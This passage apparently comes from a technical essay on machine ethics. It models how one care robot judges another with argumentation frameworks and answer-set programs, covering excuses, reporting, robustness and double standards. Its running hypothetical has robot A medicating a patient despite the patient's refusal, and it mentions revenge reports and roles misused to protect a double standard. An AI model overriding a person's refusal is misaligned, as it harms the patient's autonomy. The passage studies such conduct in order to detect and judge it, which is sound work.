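- `report`: A is to blame for overriding a refusal, so I should report it.
- `inform`: I should tell A about the refusal, so that it doesn't do this again.
- `unaware`: Nobody had told A about the refusal.

The argument `unaware` attacks `report`, so B accepts `unaware` and `inform`. Then B finds a log entry showing that A had received the refusal before it acted. This adds an argument, `message`, which attacks both `unaware` and `inform`, since there is no point in telling A about a refusal it has already received. B now accepts `message` and `report`. The grounded extension gives both results, so B doesn't have to choose between extensions.

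Boissier and colleagues summarize a psychological model by Malle and colleagues that suggests other arguments that could attack the verdict. In this model, people first detect that somebody violated a norm, then look for a causal link to the agent, then ask whether the violation was intentional, and finally consider the reasons for it. A could have a reply at every step. The patient might have changed his mind, a nurse might have given the medication, A might have confused two patients, or A might have acted to prevent a greater harm.

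An excuse such as "A did not know" should attack only the claim that A is to blame, not the norm against overriding refusals. In π-NoCCHIO, an exception attacks the norm, and if it succeeds, there was no violation. If the excuse worked this way, B would conclude that A had done nothing wrong and would have no reason to correct it.

B also has to decide who must prove what A knew. Here, B accepts `unaware` until it finds evidence against it. If B instead treated "A knew" and "A did not know" as two assumptions that attack each other, the grounded extension would contain neither, so B could not reach a verdict until it found the log entry.

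### Running the other robot's framework

"A did not know" is a good excuse only if the missing information would have made a difference. If the patient was healthy and A gave him medication for no reason, A's ignorance of the refusal would be irrelevant. But the argument `unaware` would still attack `report`, unless someone had added an argument about the patient's health.

B can check this by running A's framework on A's beliefs, as Robin did with Little John's beliefs. A knew about the risk but not the refusal, so its framework has a single stable extension, which contains both principles and supports giving the medication. B therefore excuses A. If A also had no evidence of a risk, its framework would not support giving the medication, and B would not excuse it.

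B should not use A's weights as well. Suppose A knew about the refusal but its designer gave refusals a weight of 5 instead of 9. If B used A's weights, giving the medication would outweigh the refusal by 7 to 5, and B would approve of A for ignoring the patient's refusal, much as a fully informed judge approves of Prince John's taxes.

A's manufacturer may also object to another company's robot reading A's framework. Alcaraz raises a similar concern about avatars, which can contain private information that stakeholders might prefer to withhold. He proposes removing the avatars from the taxi after training and reconnecting them only to investigate an incident, with something like a search warrant. For the two robots, the hospital could hold A's framework and run it for B, so that B receives only the result.

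### Both robots in one program

The remaining design puts everything into one ASP program. In the obvious encoding, the solver guesses one extension for B's facts and one for A's. No rule can then derive that *every* extension supports giving the medication, because that conclusion would depend on more than one answer set.

Naming the possible sets of principles solves this problem, as naming the scenarios did for Ben's blameworthiness. With two principles there are four sets:

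```
fact(b,risk).  fact(b,refusal).
fact(a,risk).  fact(a,refusal) :- told(a).
view(a;b).  act(give;withhold).  principle(autonomy;beneficence).
set(none;aut;ben;both).
has((aut;both),autonomy).  has((ben;both),beneficence).

supports(V,S,give)       :- has(S,beneficence), fact(V,risk).
supports(V,S,withhold)   :- has(S,autonomy), fact(V,refusal).
attacks(V,S,autonomy)    :- supports(V,S,give), fact(V,refusal).
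attacks(V,S,beneficence) :- supports(V,S,withhold), fact(V,risk).

unstable(V,S) :- attacks(V,S,P), has(S,P).
unstable(V,S) :- view(V), set(S), principle(P),
                 not has(S,P), not attacks(V,S,P).
stable(V,S)   :- view(V), set(S), not unstable(V,S).
```

Here `V` is the robot whose facts the program uses, and `S` is a set of principles. A set is unstable if it attacks one of its own principles or fails to attack one it leaves out. The program derives `stable(b,aut)`, `stable(b,ben)` and `stable(a,both)`, which are the extensions described above.

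The other rules judge A and choose B's action:

```
some(V,X)    :- stable(V,S), supports(V,S,X).
missing(V,X) :- act(X), stable(V,S), not supports(V,S,X).
every(V,X)   :- some(V,X), not missing(V,X).

done(a,give).  strength(give,7).  strength(withhold,9).
fault     :- done(a,X), strength(X,W), some(b,Y), strength(Y,U), U > W.
excused   :- done(a,X), every(a,X).
inform(a) :- fault, excused.
report(a) :- fault, not excused.
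```

A is at fault if B's facts support a stronger act than the one A performed. A is excused if every extension of A's own framework supports what A did. The program derives `fault`, `excused` and `inform(a)`, so B tells A about the refusal. If B finds the log entry and adds the fact `told(a)`, A's framework has the same two extensions as B's. The program then no longer derives `excused`, and derives `report(a)` instead of `inform(a)`.

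There is a mistake in this program that would be easy to miss. When B informs A of the refusal, `told(a)` becomes true. The next time the program runs, A loses its excuse for something it did before B told it anything, and B reports it. The fix is to give the messages and acts dates and count only what A had heard before it acted:

```
fact(a,refusal) :- told(a,T), acted(a,S), T < S.
```

This rule replaces the one that uses `told(a)`. The same mistake could occur in the design with a separate premise, but it is more likely in a single program because every part can use every fact.

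### How the choice of extension changes the blame

Suppose A knew about the refusal, so its facts are the same as B's. The verdict then depends on how B uses the extensions:

| When B blames A | If A gives | If A withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Unless every stable extension supports the act | Blamed | Blamed |
| Unless some stable extension supports the act | Not blamed | Not blamed |
| If the facts support a stronger act | Blamed | Not blamed |

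The strictest standard, sceptical acceptance, blames A whatever it does. Sceptical acceptance is a careful way for an agent to decide which of its own beliefs to rely on, but when it is applied to other agents' conduct, it puts the burden of proof on them. A careful judge would blame A only if every extension counted against its act, which is the standard in the middle row.

The grounded extension doesn't avoid the choice, because on these facts it contains neither principle and so supports neither act. B still has to decide what that means for A. Boissier and colleagues suggest that an agent's criterion for accepting arguments should express its theory of the right, but they know of no research on whether the standard criteria can express principles such as double effect. Until such research exists, the designer has to choose the criterion on moral grounds.

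The choice can depend on what B will do with the verdict. B could inform A whenever the weights favour another act, since a message does little harm. It could recommend a penalty only when no extension supports what A did. Under this scheme, if A knowingly overrode the refusal, B would send the case to a person without recommending a penalty.

### When robots report each other

Reporting is an act too, so A can judge B for it. Suppose both robots follow the rule that it is justified to report an agent whose own report is unjustified:

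```
justified(X) :- reports(X,Y), not justified(Y).
```

If A and B report each other, there are two answer sets, one in which A's report is justified and one in which B's is. If A reports B, B reports C and C reports A, there is no answer set. In a single program, B would then also lose its conclusions about everything else, including its own patients.

Dates solve this problem too. The following rules allow a report only in response to an earlier fault, and treat any other report as a new fault:

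```
justified(X,T) :- reports(X,Y,T), fault(Y,S), S < T.
fault(X,T)     :- reports(X,_,T), not justified(X,T).
```

Suppose A knowingly overrides the refusal at time 1, B reports it at time 2, and A reports B in revenge at time 3. The program contains `fault(a,1)`, so B's report is justified and A's is a second fault. If A had an excuse at time 1, there is no earlier fault, so B's report is unjustified and A may report it. Each verdict depends only on earlier ones, so the program always has exactly one answer set.

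These rules are harsh on B if B reported A in good faith before learning of A's excuse. B would need its own excuse, based on what it knew at time 2.

### Arguments that block every verdict

A single self-attacking argument can remove every stable extension, and this danger is greater when the accused can contribute arguments. For example, A could submit "this argument is false". If B then ran the two-rule program for stable extensions on a framework that also contained B's own options, the program would have no answer set and B could not decide anything.

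The program with named sets is more robust, because it would still have an answer set in which it derives no stable sets. But if B's framework had no stable set, the program would not derive `fault`, and A would escape judgement. If only A's framework had none, the program would not derive `excused`, and B would report A because A's principles were incoherent.

Alcaraz recommends the grounded extension, which always exists and is unique. If the stakeholders' arguments still leave a norm undecided after his program has applied an order of precedence among them, the program treats the norm as not applying, which gives the accused the benefit of the doubt.

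Baldi and colleagues describe another option, semi-stable extensions. These are admissible sets that, together with the arguments they attack, cover as much of the framework as possible. If A adds a self-attacking argument to B's framework, the semi-stable extensions are still the one with beneficence and the one with autonomy, so B could continue to judge A as before. This seems better for the two robots than the grounded extension, because both sides of the conflict remain available to B.

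### The cost of modelling other agents

The number of named sets doubles with each principle. Two principles require four sets for each robot, but twenty would require more than a million. The number of frameworks also grows if the robots consider what the others believe about each other. On a ward with five robots, B would need 21 frameworks: its own, one for each of the four others, and 16 for what each of those four believes about each of its four colleagues.

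The grounded extension is much faster to compute. Alcaraz reports an average of about 6 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. At that rate, 21 such graphs would take about an eighth of a second, plus the time to build the arguments from what B has observed.

B can avoid most of the heavy computation because every stable extension contains the grounded extension. If the grounded extension of A's framework supports what A did, every stable extension does too, so B can excuse A without searching for them. (B should still check that the framework has a stable extension if its rules require one.) The grounded extension is enough in the original case, because on A's facts it contains both principles. B needs to search for stable extensions only if the grounded extension doesn't settle the question.

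B can also limit which of A's beliefs it models. It needs A's beliefs about the patient, but A's beliefs about the other robots matter only if A offers them as an excuse, for instance by claiming it thought another robot had obtained the patient's consent.

### One standard for oneself and others

If B uses separate programs to judge others and to choose its own actions, it can judge A more strictly than itself. Suppose B allows itself any act that at least one extension supports, but blames other robots unless every extension supports what they did. B could then medicate a patient who refuses and report A for doing the same. Neither program contains an error, so a tester who checked them separately might not notice the inconsistency.

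Cointe and colleagues reduce this risk by using the same process to decide what to do and to judge others. But their verdict rules include the condition `A!=B`, which stops an agent from judging itself. Robin can call Little John unethical for giving to Peter, but if Robin himself gave to Peter, the program would produce no verdict on him. Without that condition, Robin would have to judge himself too.

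The program for the two robots has a similar limitation, because it names A in every rule about fault. Replacing `a` with a variable would let B judge its own acts:

```
fault(D)   :- done(D,X), strength(X,W), some(b,Y), strength(Y,U), U > W.
excused(D) :- done(D,X), every(D,X).
```

This change treats B unfairly. Suppose B also medicated the patient before it heard of the refusal. B's facts now include the refusal, and the program no longer records that B was once unaware of it. B would therefore excuse A but not itself. To apply the same standard to both, B has to store what it believed when it acted, just as it reconstructs what A believed.

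A tester could check for double standards by taking a case that B has judged and swapping the two robots' names, beliefs and options. If B judges A at fault in the original case, it should judge itself at fault in the swapped case, and it should not choose the act it faulted when it faces the same situation.

When exchanging the robots, the tester should also exchange their roles, so that only the names differ. If the hospital has authorized B but not A to give medication in emergencies, B may rightly do something for which it would report A. But a designer could misuse roles to protect a double standard, for example by defining a role that only B has and exempting that role from the rules about refusals. The exchange test would not detect this, because A would receive the exemption along with the role, so somebody would have to ask why the role carries it.
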